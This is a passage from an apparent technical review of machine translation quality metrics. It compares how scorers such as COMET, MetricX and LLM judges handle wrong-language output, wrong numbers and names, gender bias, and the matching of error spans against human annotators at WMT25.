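This gives 76% when p is about 0.61. Nearly twenty of the scorers had an F1 of exactly 76%, so presumably about six in ten of the Arabic translations were catastrophic and these scorers could do no better than flag every translation. The best scorers beat that baseline by only 8 points, while the human beat it by 22. Catastrophic translations were much rarer in Bhojpuri and Serbian, so the source-only baseline was far lower and the scorers' results are more informative.

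The second annotator had no clear advantage over the scorers on Estonian, Icelandic or Russian. The annotator scored 24% on Estonian, against 23% for GPT-4.1, and several scorers did better on Icelandic. Lavie and colleagues don't attribute the catastrophic translations in these languages to wrong-language output. Two people can easily agree that a text is in the wrong script, but they may well disagree on whether a poor translation deserves 8 points or 20. Where the F1 between two humans is only 13%, there is little human agreement for a scorer to match.

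The mechanism doesn't neatly explain why CometKiwi, which isn't given the requested language, beat COMET-22 on all three problem languages even though COMET-22 had a reference. CometKiwi may give low scores to mixed or unusual text whatever language the user asked for, which would help it on these three languages but not against fluent Catalan.

chrF's 17% on Serbian is also surprising, because a Latin-script translation should share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and so be easy for chrF to detect. Lavie and colleagues don't explain this result or break down the catastrophic translations by cause. Perhaps many of them had a different fault, or the references were unsuitable for chrF. Either way, the Serbian column isn't a clean test of script detection.

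### Mixed-language and empty output

The mixed-language test in MSLC25 has 18 news segments, each with a Japanese source, a Chinese reference, and two candidate translations. One candidate is entirely in English, the wrong language. The other mixes English and Chinese so that a reader of both languages would get the full content.

| Scorer | Mixed text scored higher | English text scored higher |
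|---|---|---|
| All baselines with a reference | 18 | 0 |
| mr7.2.1 (prompted Gemma 3, no reference) | 18 | 0 |
| Polycand-2 (fine-tuned encoder, no reference) | 17 | 1 |
| MetricX-25 | 2 | 16 |
| CometKiwi | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT (probability under Gemma 3, no reference) | 1 | 17 |

Knowles and colleagues leave open how mixed text should be scored, since that depends on the audience. Still, it's odd to prefer a text with no Chinese when the user wanted Chinese. A quality advantage for the English candidate may also have influenced these results, because it was the original text from which translators produced the Japanese and the Chinese. There were only eighteen segments, but each scorer was very consistent.

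After the first ACES tests, Amrhein and colleagues recommended that developers model the language explicitly. MetricX-25's input names the target language, but the metric still rated the English text better in 16 of 18 cases. A label can only help if the training data includes examples in which ignoring it leads to the wrong score, and the translations that professionals have scored for WMT are mostly in the requested language.

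In a smaller experiment, regional labels did not change which spelling any scorer preferred. Knowles and colleagues scored 20 pairs of English sentences that differed only in British or American spelling, and labelled the target as English, British English or American English. Polycand-2 preferred the American spelling in 16 pairs even when the label specified British English.

An empty translation preserves no meaning, so a human following the guidelines would give it 0. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET-22 gave empty translations average scores of 0.335 to 0.392 in four language directions. CometKiwi gave them 0.537 for German to English, where the real translations averaged 0.794, and it scored the empty translation above the real one in 8 of 550 segments. Its scores for empty translations also varied with the source, although the correct score is always 0.

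Newer scorers handle empty text unevenly, and can be reliable when the translation is empty but not when the source is, or the reverse. Knowles and colleagues gave them empty translations of punctuation marks, words, phrases and longer segments, ten of each. UvA-MT gave every empty translation the same very low score. MetricX-25's scores were around the middle of its usual range, and mr7.2.1 gave most of them very low scores but put some of the longer segments in the top half. When the source was empty and the output contained text, mr7.2.1 always gave 0, while UvA-MT gave higher scores to longer invented text.

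### Checking the language separately

Both problems have an obvious remedy outside the scorer. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving empty output a score of 0, then running a language identifier (a classifier that predicts a text's language) and giving 0 to any output in an unexpected language. They also recommend checking with BLEU or chrF. Moghe and colleagues gave wrong-language errors a low weight in their overall ACES score partly because automatic tools can easily identify them.

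For well-resourced languages, language-identification measures do seem to detect text in the wrong language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation for 1,600 languages, compares automatic measures with human judgement and finds that the language-identification measures successfully detected such text. But the comparison covered only translation between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian, and the languages in each pair are not difficult to tell apart.

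The three WMT25 failures would test a language identifier in very different ways. Detecting the Serbian failure only requires checking which alphabet the characters belong to. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes building a translation model for about 200 languages, used a similar check that compared the characters in a text with those expected for its language. This check wouldn't separate Bhojpuri from Hindi, because both use the same script. An identifier that returns one label per segment may also label a mixture as Bhojpuri if most of its words are Bhojpuri.

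Egyptian Arabic is even harder to identify because it shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians use for most formal writing. A short sentence may be acceptable in both. WMT26 kept Egyptian Arabic among its priority languages and added Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy. An identifier would need enough training text in these two to distinguish them from neighbouring languages.

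Closely related national languages cause similar confusion. *No Language Left Behind* lists Standard Malay and Indonesian as one of the most frequently confused pairs, and describes mislabeled training text, such as Javanese poems on Indonesian websites. Identifiers trained on clean, fluent sentences also have trouble with ungrammatical or incomplete ones. Weak translation systems produce such sentences, so the check may be least reliable for the systems whose output most needs it.

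False alarms can distort a system's score when flagged segments get 0. Suppose a system's translations average 0.850 and are all in the right language, but the identifier wrongly rejects 3% of them. The average falls to about 0.825, a bigger drop than the 0.017 gap that usually separates two systems in annotators' judgment. If the identifier makes more mistakes on one system's style than on another's, it can reverse their ranking. Sending doubtful segments to a person, or requiring high confidence before rejecting one, would reduce this risk but let more wrong-language text through.

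Legitimate foreign words add to the false alarms. ACES includes an example about the song "The Toxic Waltz", where the correct German translation keeps the English title and the worse one translates it. An identifier might correctly label that sentence as German because the rest of it is in German, but a playlist entry containing only the title would look untranslated. So would a company name, a quotation or a line of code.

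A reference helps with these cases because it shows what should stay in the original language. chrF, which uses a reference, ranked 98% of the 100 "do not translate" pairs correctly, while CometKiwi, which does not, ranked 89% correctly in 2022 and 76% in 2023. With a reference, a language identifier could compare the candidate's language with the reference's in each segment and accept English wherever the human translator had kept it. A live translation service has no reference, so it would need a list of protected names or some other rule for when to leave text untranslated.

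## Wrong numbers, names and ambiguous words

If the English version of the train notice has platform 9 where the German has "Gleis 7", a traveller who trusts it misses the train because of one wrong digit. The sentence still reads well, with nothing missing or added.

In ACES, Moghe and colleagues put wrong numbers, names, dates and units in the same category as nonsense words and single invented words. This category has 10,270 pairs. The table shows how often some scorers from the 2023 round rated the correct translation higher than the incorrect one.

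| Scorer | Uses a reference | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 29% |
| BERTScore | Yes | 47% |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 56% |
| GEMBA-MQM | No | 65% |
| CometKiwi | No | 73% |
| xCOMET-Ensemble | Yes | 78% |
| MetricX-23-QE | No | 80% |
| MetricX-23 | Yes | 83% |

BLEU and BERTScore, which compare the candidate only with the reference, do worse than chance here. Using a reference doesn't necessarily make a scorer do badly, since MetricX-23 also uses one and does best of the eight.

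The 2022 MetricX models trained on MQM scores did better here than those trained on direct assessments, though they did worse on wrong-language text. The smaller model got 84% of these pairs right when trained on MQM scores and 75% when trained on direct assessments. The larger model got 86% and 77%. A plausible reason is that MQM annotators are professionals who look for these specific errors, while a non-expert giving a quick score from 0 to 100 may miss a wrong digit.

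Scorers can also penalize these errors too lightly. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) made minimal pairs by changing one thing in a decent translation, such as replacing "Stephen Colbert" with "John Oliver" or "recommended" with "didn't recommend". COMET-QE reacted more strongly to misspelled and repeated words than to a replaced name, even though a reader can correct a misspelling but can't tell from the English sentence that the name is wrong.

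### When the wrong candidate has the reference's wording

Most neural scorers had little trouble detecting wrong numbers at WMT in 2021. The test there compared a translation with a copy in which only a number had been changed. Real candidates also differ in wording, and the one with the wrong number may resemble the reference more closely.

Moghe and colleagues therefore tested names and numbers at three levels of difficulty. They took paraphrases of the same sentence from PAWS-X, a multilingual dataset, and altered a digit, a letter, or a whole number or name. In their example, the reference for a Spanish sentence is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album," and the error replaces Madonna with Garza.

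| Level | Correct candidate | Incorrect candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | The same sentence with "Garza" for "Madonna" |
| 2 | As at level 1 | The reference with "Garza" for "Madonna" |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | As at level 2 |

Each sentence here has eleven words, so it contains eight four-word sequences. Counting how many of these sequences also occur in the reference shows what changes between levels.

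| Level | Shared words, correct | Shared words, incorrect | Shared sequences, correct | Shared sequences, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

At level 3 the incorrect candidate scores higher on both counts. Matching by word vectors narrows the gap, but the incorrect candidate can still score higher. For example, if identical words have a similarity of 1, "Garza" and "Madonna" have 0.6, and the five new words in the correct candidate average 0.7, the incorrect candidate gets (10 + 0.6) / 11 = 0.96 and the correct one gets (6 + 5 × 0.7) / 11 = 0.86.

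Moghe and colleagues averaged the results of all scorers except BLEU and similar overlap measures. From level 1 to level 3, results fell much more steeply for reference-based scorers than for reference-free ones. The sources and errors are of the same kind at every level, so the extra drop suggests that the reference's wording affected the scores.

Another test uses PAWS-X sentences that keep nearly all of the reference's words but rearrange them so that the meaning changes. For instance, a band that plays alternative metal with industrial metal influences might become one that plays industrial metal with alternative metal influences. Reference-based scorers averaged a τ of 0.05 and reference-free ones 0.24, which means they ranked 52% and 62% of pairs correctly. The standard deviation was 0.17 in both groups, so a reference-based scorer one standard deviation above average only about matched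 the average reference-free one. Word overlap with the reference can't be the whole difficulty, though, because the reference-free scorers also did poorly.

Synonyms cause problems here too, as they did with untranslated words. When the correct candidate used a synonym instead of the reference's word, the τ of reference-based scorers fell by 0.21 on invented words and by 0.32 on overly literal translations, or roughly 10 and 16 percentage points of accuracy. The τ of reference-free scorers barely changed on invented words and rose slightly on literal translations.

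Word overlap affects scores most when the incorrect candidate is the reference with one noun swapped, as in the overtranslation test, where "movie" might become "cinema verite". BLEU got 8% of those pairs right in 2023, COMET-22 75% and MetricX-23 about 90%. Trained scorers clearly do more than count shared words, although the three-level test shows that shared wording still influences their scores.

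### How much the source counts

Most trained scorers that use a reference also receive the source, which would settle the Madonna example. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured how much the source affects the score. They took 6,902 correct translations from ACES, in 14 language directions, and scored each one three times: with its own source and reference, with the source replaced by another example's, and with the reference replaced by another example's. If a scorer judges faithfulness to the source, an unrelated source should lower the score drastically, and an unrelated reference should lower it less.

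| Scorer | Matching inputs | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference | Reference effect ÷ source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET takes only 0.04 off the score of a translation of an entirely different sentence, as long as the translation agrees with the reference. The reference had a larger effect than the source in all but 32 of the 6,902 examples. This fits COMET's design, in which the reference's vector enters the final network directly while the source enters only through comparisons with the candidate. Training probably adds to the imbalance. The reference nearly always has the same meaning as the source and is in the candidate's language, so a network can predict human scores well without learning the harder comparison across languages.

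xCOMET-XXL loses about half its score when the source is unrelated. Gain and colleagues suggest that training it to detect errors made it use the source more. A simpler reason may be that one of the regression runs behind its final number has no reference at all.

MetricX-24's results differ by translation direction, which the average doesn't show. The reference had 1.68 times the effect of the source for translations into English, but the two had equal effects for translations out of English. Gain and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on whichever text is in English, but they can't confirm this because every direction they tested has English on one side.

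Replacing the source with an unrelated sentence is a crude test. Scorers' training data presumably contains few such mismatches, and a scorer that detects a source about another topic could still miss a 7 that became a 9. Gain and colleagues warn that a scorer that responds to the source doesn't necessarily understand it.

### Pairs that only the source can settle

ACES has a finer test, in which only the source shows which of two candidate translations is correct. In the German source "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin", the baker is a woman. The English reference, "The manager fired the baker", doesn't specify the baker's gender. One candidate has "female baker" and the other has "male baker". Other pairs test words with several senses, such as English "bank", which can translate the German word for a riverside or the one for a financial institution. Each candidate adds a cue for one of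 the senses.

The table shows the share of pairs that each scorer ranked correctly. Each of the three reference-based scorers is followed by a related reference-free one. The job columns separate stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones.

| Scorer | Woman in "male" job | Man in "male" job | Woman in "female" job | Man in "female" job | Common sense of a word | Rare sense |
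|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 | 7% | 94% | 47% | 53% | 61% | 39% |
| MetricX-23-QE-b (no reference) | 98% | 98% | 100% | 86% | 82% | 75% |
| COMET-22 | 97% | 69% | 100% | 19% | 78% | 52% |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | 100% | 72% | 100% | 41% | 87% | 69% |
| xCOMET-Ensemble | 93% | 96% | 97% | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| xCOMET-QE-Ensemble (no reference) | 97% | 96% | 99% | 77% | 87% | 74% |

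MetricX-23 gives "male" the higher score about 94% of the time, whoever the source describes. It is therefore right 94% of the time for men and 7% of the time for women in the same kind of job. Random guessing would put every column near 50%. BERTScore, which never receives the source, shows the same pattern, with a τ of −0.614 for women in "male" jobs and 0.618 for men in them.

The clearest case is the English word "since", which can mean "because" or "from that time on". MetricX-23 gave the temporal meaning the higher score in all 212 pairs, so it was right in every temporal pair and wrong in every causal one. Its τ over all the columns and the "since" pairs averages 0.001. That average alone would suggest random guessing, although the scorer always favored the same meaning.

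COMET-22 leans the other way, towards "female". In "male" jobs, it is right for 97% of women and 69% of men. It therefore makes some use of the source, because a scorer that ignored the source and was right for 97% of the women would be right for only 3% of the men. But COMET-22 is still wrong about four out of five men in "female" jobs. Two scorers with reasonable records at WMT can thus have opposite biases, and their agreement with human scores would not reveal either bias.

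The reference-free versions do better or about equally well in every column. Removing the reference makes a scorer depend on the source, but doesn't guarantee that it interprets the source correctly. CometKiwi still gets only 41% of the cases with men in "female" jobs right, and xCOMET-QE-Ensemble gets only 40% right for the causal meaning of "since", compared with 96% for the temporal meaning.

In another ACES test, Moghe and colleagues took sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and removed the clause that explains it, either from the reference alone or from both the reference and the source. Having the clause in the source helped most of the reference-free scorers more than it helped any reference-based one. But all these tests deliberately make the reference useless, so they overstate how often a scorer in ordinary use would need the source to choose between translations.

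### Masculine and feminine versions of equal quality

Sometimes the source doesn't specify a person's gender. English "the engineer", like its Finnish or Turkish equivalent, can refer to anyone, but in many languages the translator has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Both forms are then correct and should get the same score.

GAMBIT+, a challenge set that Filandrianos and colleagues submitted to WMT25, tests this with three source languages and 11 target languages. Each of the 33 language pairs has more than 8,500 source texts. Every text has a masculine and a feminine translation, which differ only in the occupation's gender and the words that must agree with it. The occupations come from an international classification of jobs, so they cover many more than the usual examples of doctors and nurses.

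Lavie and colleagues report that all ten scorers gave the masculine and feminine versions significantly different scores. With so many texts, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. The average normalised gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for the Polycand and Polyic scorers. Most scorers gave higher scores to the masculine version overall, but to the feminine version for jobs such as nursing, midwifery and cleaning. The gaps were larger for English sources and for translations into Arabic, Russian and Icelandic.

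UvA-MT's score is the probability that a language model assigns to the translation, so it presumably reflects how often each form occurs in text. rankedCOMET replaces COMET-22's scores with ranks, which could turn a small difference into a large one. The Polycand scorers have very small gaps, so a learned scorer can come close to neutrality.

*Watching the Watchers* (2024) reports a similar bias in quality estimation, with masculine forms scoring higher when the source doesn't specify gender. Even when context makes the gender clear, scorers make more mistakes about women than about men, so a fixed preference can reduce accuracy as well as fairness.

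### What a reference is worth

Gain and colleagues conclude that quality estimation should be the primary way to judge whether a translation preserves meaning, with references as supporting evidence. Their argument starts from the fact that a reference is one translator's version. For example, in "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," the proposal could be either man's. If the translator's wording makes it Mohan's, a candidate translation that keeps the ambiguity is more faithful than the reference, but a reference-based scorer may penalise it for that.

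References are useful in practice because they show which language the user wants and usually contain the right numbers and names. A scorer can then detect the platform 9 error by comparing two English sentences, even if its encoder knows little of the source language. References also helped in the WMT25 results, where COMET-22 ranked systems much better than CometKiwi did. Gain and colleagues would rightly answer that agreement with human scores doesn't prove faithfulness to the source, but a scorer that uses the source badly is not obviously better than one that uses a reference well.

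How much a reference helps depends on its quality. At WMT25, annotators scored the human references alongside the machine translations. In five language pairs, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic, the reference alone ranked first. In three others it ranked near the middle, at around tenth of 19 for English to Russian, around twelfth of 19 for English to Chinese and around tenth of 21 for Czech to German. Lavie and colleagues compared each scorer's system-level agreement between these two groups of language pairs.

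| Scorer | Uses a reference | Change from good to poor references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BERTScore | Yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| mr7.2.1 | No | +0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | +0.199 |

The three scorers that topped the 2025 segment-level results were among those that lost the most, as expected if poor references make them less accurate, but the comparison has a confound. Llama 3.1 scored without a reference, so the reference's quality can't have caused its gain of 0.199. The languages are a more likely cause, since small models handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. If easier languages helped the other scorers too, poor references hurt YiSi-1 more than the table suggests. The same effect might explain why COMET-22 lost so little even though it depends on the reference.

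Developers can use both kinds of evidence. Gain and colleagues suggest scoring the candidate against the source and the reference separately, hiding the reference at random during training, or training on deliberately mismatched sources and references. They say each approach would need testing. Moghe and colleagues recommend adding paraphrases to the training data so that a scorer learns not to reward shared wording.

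### Language models as judges

GEMBA-MQM, a scorer built on GPT-4 that lists errors, got only 65% of the word-level pairs right in 2023, though it could in principle compare every number and name with the source. As with omissions, its average penalty was still large. The average across all mistranslations was 1.57 times the interquartile range of its WMT scores, compared with 0.72 for CometKiwi and 0.41 for MetricX-23.

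Language models can also rely on a reference. Gain and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked 89.1% of system pairs correctly when given the reference and the translation, but 87.6% when also given the source. Gain and colleagues think that removing the source because of this result would mean designing the judge around the model's difficulty with comparing languages. That difficulty has probably shrunk, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model and GPT-4.1 led the 2025 system rankings without a reference.

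The 2025 experiments by Gogoulou and colleagues included swapped names, numbers, dates and genders, as well as negations and antonyms. Each language direction had 100 examples, spread as evenly as possible over these and other error types, so there were only about ten of each. A model that missed every wrong number could still identify about nine in ten of the faulty translations, so a good overall result is weak evidence that a model catches wrong platform numbers.

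An ordinary program can help catch wrong numbers. Moghe and colleagues used one to find amounts and units when they labelled conversion errors. A translation service could similarly extract the figures from the source and the candidate and flag any that don't match. It would have to accept "2:30 p.m." for "14:30", and 30.5 metres for 100 feet, a correct conversion in one of the ACES tests. Names are harder because spellings change between languages and scripts. Moghe and colleagues could build their name and number test for only the 42 language pairs where they had software that recognises names in the target language.

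## Marking errors instead of scoring them, compared with a second human

A scorer that marks "9" as a major error shows an editor that the train sentence has the wrong platform, which a quality score alone can't do. Researchers can also compare each of its marks with a human's. At WMT25, the scorers' marks seldom matched the human ones, and the best submission, GemSpanEval, had an average F1 of 13.5%. How much of this mismatch is due to scorer error depends on what counts as a match and on how well a second person's marks would have matched the first's.

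### How scorers mark errors

xCOMET's marks are runs of the tokens it labels as errors, so their position is never in doubt. Language models write their marks out as text, and a program then has to find the place each one refers to.

Asking a model for character positions works badly. Apple's *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* tested four models, and for each one, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the model had quoted. The researchers had to search for the quoted words instead and take the first match, which is the wrong place if the same words occur earlier in the text.

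GemSpanEval, which was trained on MQM annotations from WMT 2020 to 2024, avoids this problem by using longer quotations. AIP avoids it by tagging errors in a copy of the translation. According to Lavie and colleagues, AIP also prompts the models to mark only errors they are confident about, and only the smallest piece of text responsible.

### Counting characters

Suppose a candidate reads "The train to Lyon leaves from platform 9 at 14:30, with exception of Sundays." An annotator marks "9" as a major error and "with exception of" as a minor one because the phrase lacks an article. The two marks cover 1 + 17 = 18 characters.

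A scorer marks "platform 9" (10 characters) and "with exception of" (17 characters) as major errors, for a total of 27 characters. WMT25 gives one point for each character that the scorer and the human annotator both marked with the same severity, and half a point if the severities differ. The "9" earns 1 point because the human also marked it as major, while "with exception of" earns 17 × 0.5 = 8.5 points because the human gave it a different severity.

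precision = 9.5 / 27 = 0.35

recall = 9.5 / 18 = 0.53

F1 = 2 × 0.35 × 0.53 / (0.35 + 0.53) = 0.42

A second scorer marks only "with exception of", as minor, and misses the wrong platform. It gets 17 of the 18 possible points, for an F1 of 0.97. A third marks only the "9", as major, and gets an F1 of 0.11. This measure gives the missing article 17 times the weight of the wrong platform, whereas MQM gives the platform error five times the weight of the article error.

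### Other matching rules

In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) object to the character count because annotators assign severity without regard to length, so a long mark shouldn't count for more than a short one. They compare the WMT25 measure with three rules that pair each of the scorer's marks with at most one human mark.

Under exact match, a pair counts only if both marks start and end at the same characters. Under any overlap, one shared character is enough. The third rule gives partial credit to each pair and then averages over marks, with 0 for a mark that has no partner:

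precision = average over the scorer's marks of (shared characters / length of the scorer's mark)

recall = average over the human's marks of (shared characters / length of the human's mark)

For "platform 9" against "9", precision is 1/10 and recall is 1. The table shows the F1 of the three invented scorers under each rule.

| The scorer's marks | WMT25 | Exact match | Any overlap | Partial credit |
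|---|---|---|---|---|
| "platform 9" and "with exception of", both major | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| "with exception of", minor | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "9", major | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Partial credit gives the top rank to the scorer that found both errors, but the WMT25 measure gives it to the one that missed the platform error. That order would hold even without the severity penalty, since removing it would raise the scorer that found both errors only to 0.80.

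To find out which matching rule is safest, Perrella and colleagues lengthened the error marks of four prompted language models at both ends. The marks became less precise, but their scores rose under the rule that counts any overlap as a match, so a scorer could inflate its results under that rule by marking long stretches of text. Exact-match scores dropped to almost zero after a few extra characters, which seems too strict when human annotators disagree about boundaries. Partial-credit scores fell less sharply, and the team recommends that rule.

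They then ranked 13 scorers on the two WMT25 language pairs with MQM annotations, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, leaving severity out of every measure. The table shows seven of them. The last column uses macro-averaging and the others use micro-averaging.

| Scorer | WMT25 characters | Exact match | Any overlap | Partial credit | Partial credit, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
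| GemSpanEval, no reference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| xCOMET-XL | 3 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 4 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| AutoLQA, GPT-4.1 version | 11 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| AIP, secondary version | 12 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

AIP's secondary version ranks first when error boundaries must match exactly and second from last when the scoring counts matching characters, although the marks are the same in every column.

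### Why macro-F1 rewards silence

Micro-averaging pools the marks from the whole test set and computes one F1. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each segment and takes the mean. Under macro-averaging, if the human marked nothing in a segment, a scorer gets 1 for also marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. Such segments are common, so a scorer can raise its macro-averaged F1 by marking fewer errors.

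Perrella and colleagues confirmed this by deleting marks at random. Deleting more marks raised the macro-F1 and lowered the micro-F1. The GPT-4.1 version of AutoLQA shows the same effect without any deletions. It finds only 5.8% of the human marks, which puts it last under partial credit with micro-averaging and first with macro-averaging.

The same effect helps explain why two systems swapped ranks between measures in the official WMT25 results. AIP's primary submission had by far the best macro-F1, at 30.3% against 13.5% for GemSpanEval, but scored below GemSpanEval on micro-F1, the official measure. Lavie and colleagues point to segments that weigh heavily in the pooled count, such as Egyptian Arabic translations that annotators had marked from end to end. AIP also seems to make few marks, since under partial credit its precision is 35% and its recall is 10%. Counting characters on the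 same two language pairs instead puts its recall far above its precision, presumably because some of its marks are very long or overlap.

In the 14 WMT25 language pairs with ESA annotations, 45% to 75% of the translations have no human marks. If WMT25 scored unmarked segments as Perrella and colleagues do, a program that never marked anything would have had a macro-F1 in that range, well above AIP's average.

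### A second human at WMT25

WMT25 collected two annotations for most language pairs, so Lavie and colleagues could score the second against the first as if it were another submission. The next table gives the micro-F1 for eight of the 14 language pairs. The middle column shows the best of five scorers: GemSpanEval, AIP, AutoLQA and the two sizes of xCOMET.

| From English to | GemSpanEval | Best scorer | Second human |
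|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.9% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Chinese | 6.1% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Czech | 10.1% | 10.6% | 18.2% |
| Ukrainian | 4.1% | 9.0% | 36.9% |
| Icelandic | 22.3% | 28.7% | 38.2% |
| Bhojpuri | 6.5% | 8.7% | 57.4% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 20.6% | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| Maasai | 35.4% | 35.4% | 93.4% |

Lavie and colleagues give the second human's average as 47.5%, although the 14 published figures average 40.0%. GemSpanEval's average of 13.5% includes two more language pairs, and on the same 14 it averages 13.0%. The gap is large either way, but the human figure varies widely by language. A scorer with an F1 of 12% would match the second human on Japanese but fall far short on Maasai.

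The highest human figures come from annotators marking whole segments rather than agreeing on details. In Maasai, annotators often marked the whole segment, frequently because the text was hallucinated, and in Egyptian Arabic they did so because the text was in the wrong variety. Two people who mark a whole segment as unusable agree on every character in it. In Japanese or Czech, most errors are small and isolated, so annotators have to pick out the same few words to agree.

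The Apple study found remarkably low agreement on overall ESA scores for the Maasai language pair, even between humans. Annotators apparently marked the same text as wrong but scored it quite differently, unless the two studies used different parts of the data.

Perrella and colleagues warn that WMT25 doesn't guarantee that the two ESA annotations of a translation came from different people. If some pairs came from the same person, they would agree more than annotations from two people would, and the gap between the scorers and the second human would look wider than it is.

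They avoided this risk by using older test sets in which three people had annotated each translation. One annotation served as the standard for scoring the other two and those of the language models. The figures are micro-F1 with partial credit.

| Test set | Two humans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→German, 2022 | 43.6%, 41.3% | 31.1% | 29.4% |
| English→Chinese, 2022 | 27.5%, 30.0% | 26.5% | 29.9% |
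| English→German, 2023 | 36.7%, 38.2% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
| Chinese→English, 2023 | 39.8%, 42.1% | 40.0% | 39.8% |

The humans are clearly ahead on German, but one of the two models roughly matches them on each of the Chinese test sets. The gap is much smaller than at WMT25, although the models, languages and matching rule also differ.

Earlier research on the same annotations found that automatic scorers matched or beat humans when judged only on total scores. Perrella and colleagues suggest that a scorer's mistakes may cancel out in the total. For example, a scorer that misses the wrong platform and wrongly flags "Lyon" with the same severity still gets the correct total.

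### Agreement by severity and category

MQM annotations also show whether two annotators gave an error the same severity and category. The Apple study, from October 2026, measured this agreement between pairs of humans and between language models and humans. It used WMT23 data in two language pairs and an internal set of web texts in 70 language pairs. Two marks match if they share at least one character and agree on the property being compared. The table shows the F1 for two humans and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a human.

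| Property | WMT23, humans | WMT23, Gemini | 70 pairs, humans | 70 pairs, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place only | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
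| Wrong language | – | – | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Date format | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Even by this lenient rule, humans agree on only about a third of omissions and a quarter of additions in the WMT23 data. Gemini comes close to them on major errors and mistranslations, but falls well behind on minor errors and punctuation. The mistranslation row includes mistranslated numbers. The other three models are much weaker on omissions. On the 70 language pairs, Qwen3.5 reaches 0.04 for omissions and DeepSeek-V3.1 reaches 0.02.

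The models failed differently on Egyptian Arabic. They were instructed to mark the whole translation as an error and score it 0 if it was in the wrong variety of Arabic, which the human annotators did consistently. The models instead gave these translations high scores because they were accurate, even though they were in Modern Standard Arabic. About 60% of the translations had this problem, so agreement between the models and the humans was worse than chance.

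These results may understate what current judges can do. The Apple researchers switched reasoning off for two of the four models and set it to low for a third, and all four are older than the models that led WMT26.

### Segments with no errors

A translation service may only need to know whether a segment has any errors, since it can publish a clean one without review. WMT26 asked entrants to label error-free segments, in addition to marking errors and predicting scores.

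People often disagree about which segments are error-free. In the Apple study, two humans had an F1 of 0.10 for identifying these segments on the WMT23 data and 0.18 on the 70 language pairs. Qwen3.5 did slightly better than the humans on WMT23, at 0.15. The segments are long, averaging about 140 words for English to German, and one debatable comma is enough to make a near-perfect translation count as faulty. Two humans agreed much more on WMT25's ESA data, with an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.37 for Gemini and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

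*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a scorer that produces all three outputs from one set of marks. It prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. The accuracy prompt includes the source and the translation, the fluency prompt includes only the translation, and the consistency prompt includes the whole translated document, so that the model can detect a name that changes halfway through. The program then adds up the severities to get a score, and labels a segment error-free if no mark remains.

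Kim and colleagues wrote before WMT released its human annotations, so they could only compare versions of FACET with each other. The consistency step changed about 10% of the scores but only 0.7% of the error-free labels, and the ranking of translation systems stayed the same. They attributed the small effect to the model's difficulty tracking recurring names over a long document.

### Errors that annotators first miss

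Two people can disagree because they judge the same words differently or because one of them never noticed the error. In the re-annotation study by Riley and colleagues, annotators revised their own earlier work, a colleague's, and an automatic system's without knowing whose it was, which partly separates the two causes. The percentages below are relative to the number of marks the annotators started with, first for Chinese to English and then for English to German.

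| Origin of the marks | Kept unchanged | Deleted | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | 81%, 83% | 11%, 10% | 30%, 41% |
| Another annotator | 62%, 67% | 25%, 21% | 59%, 55% |
| An automatic system | 48%, 48% | 29%, 25% | 174%, 202% |

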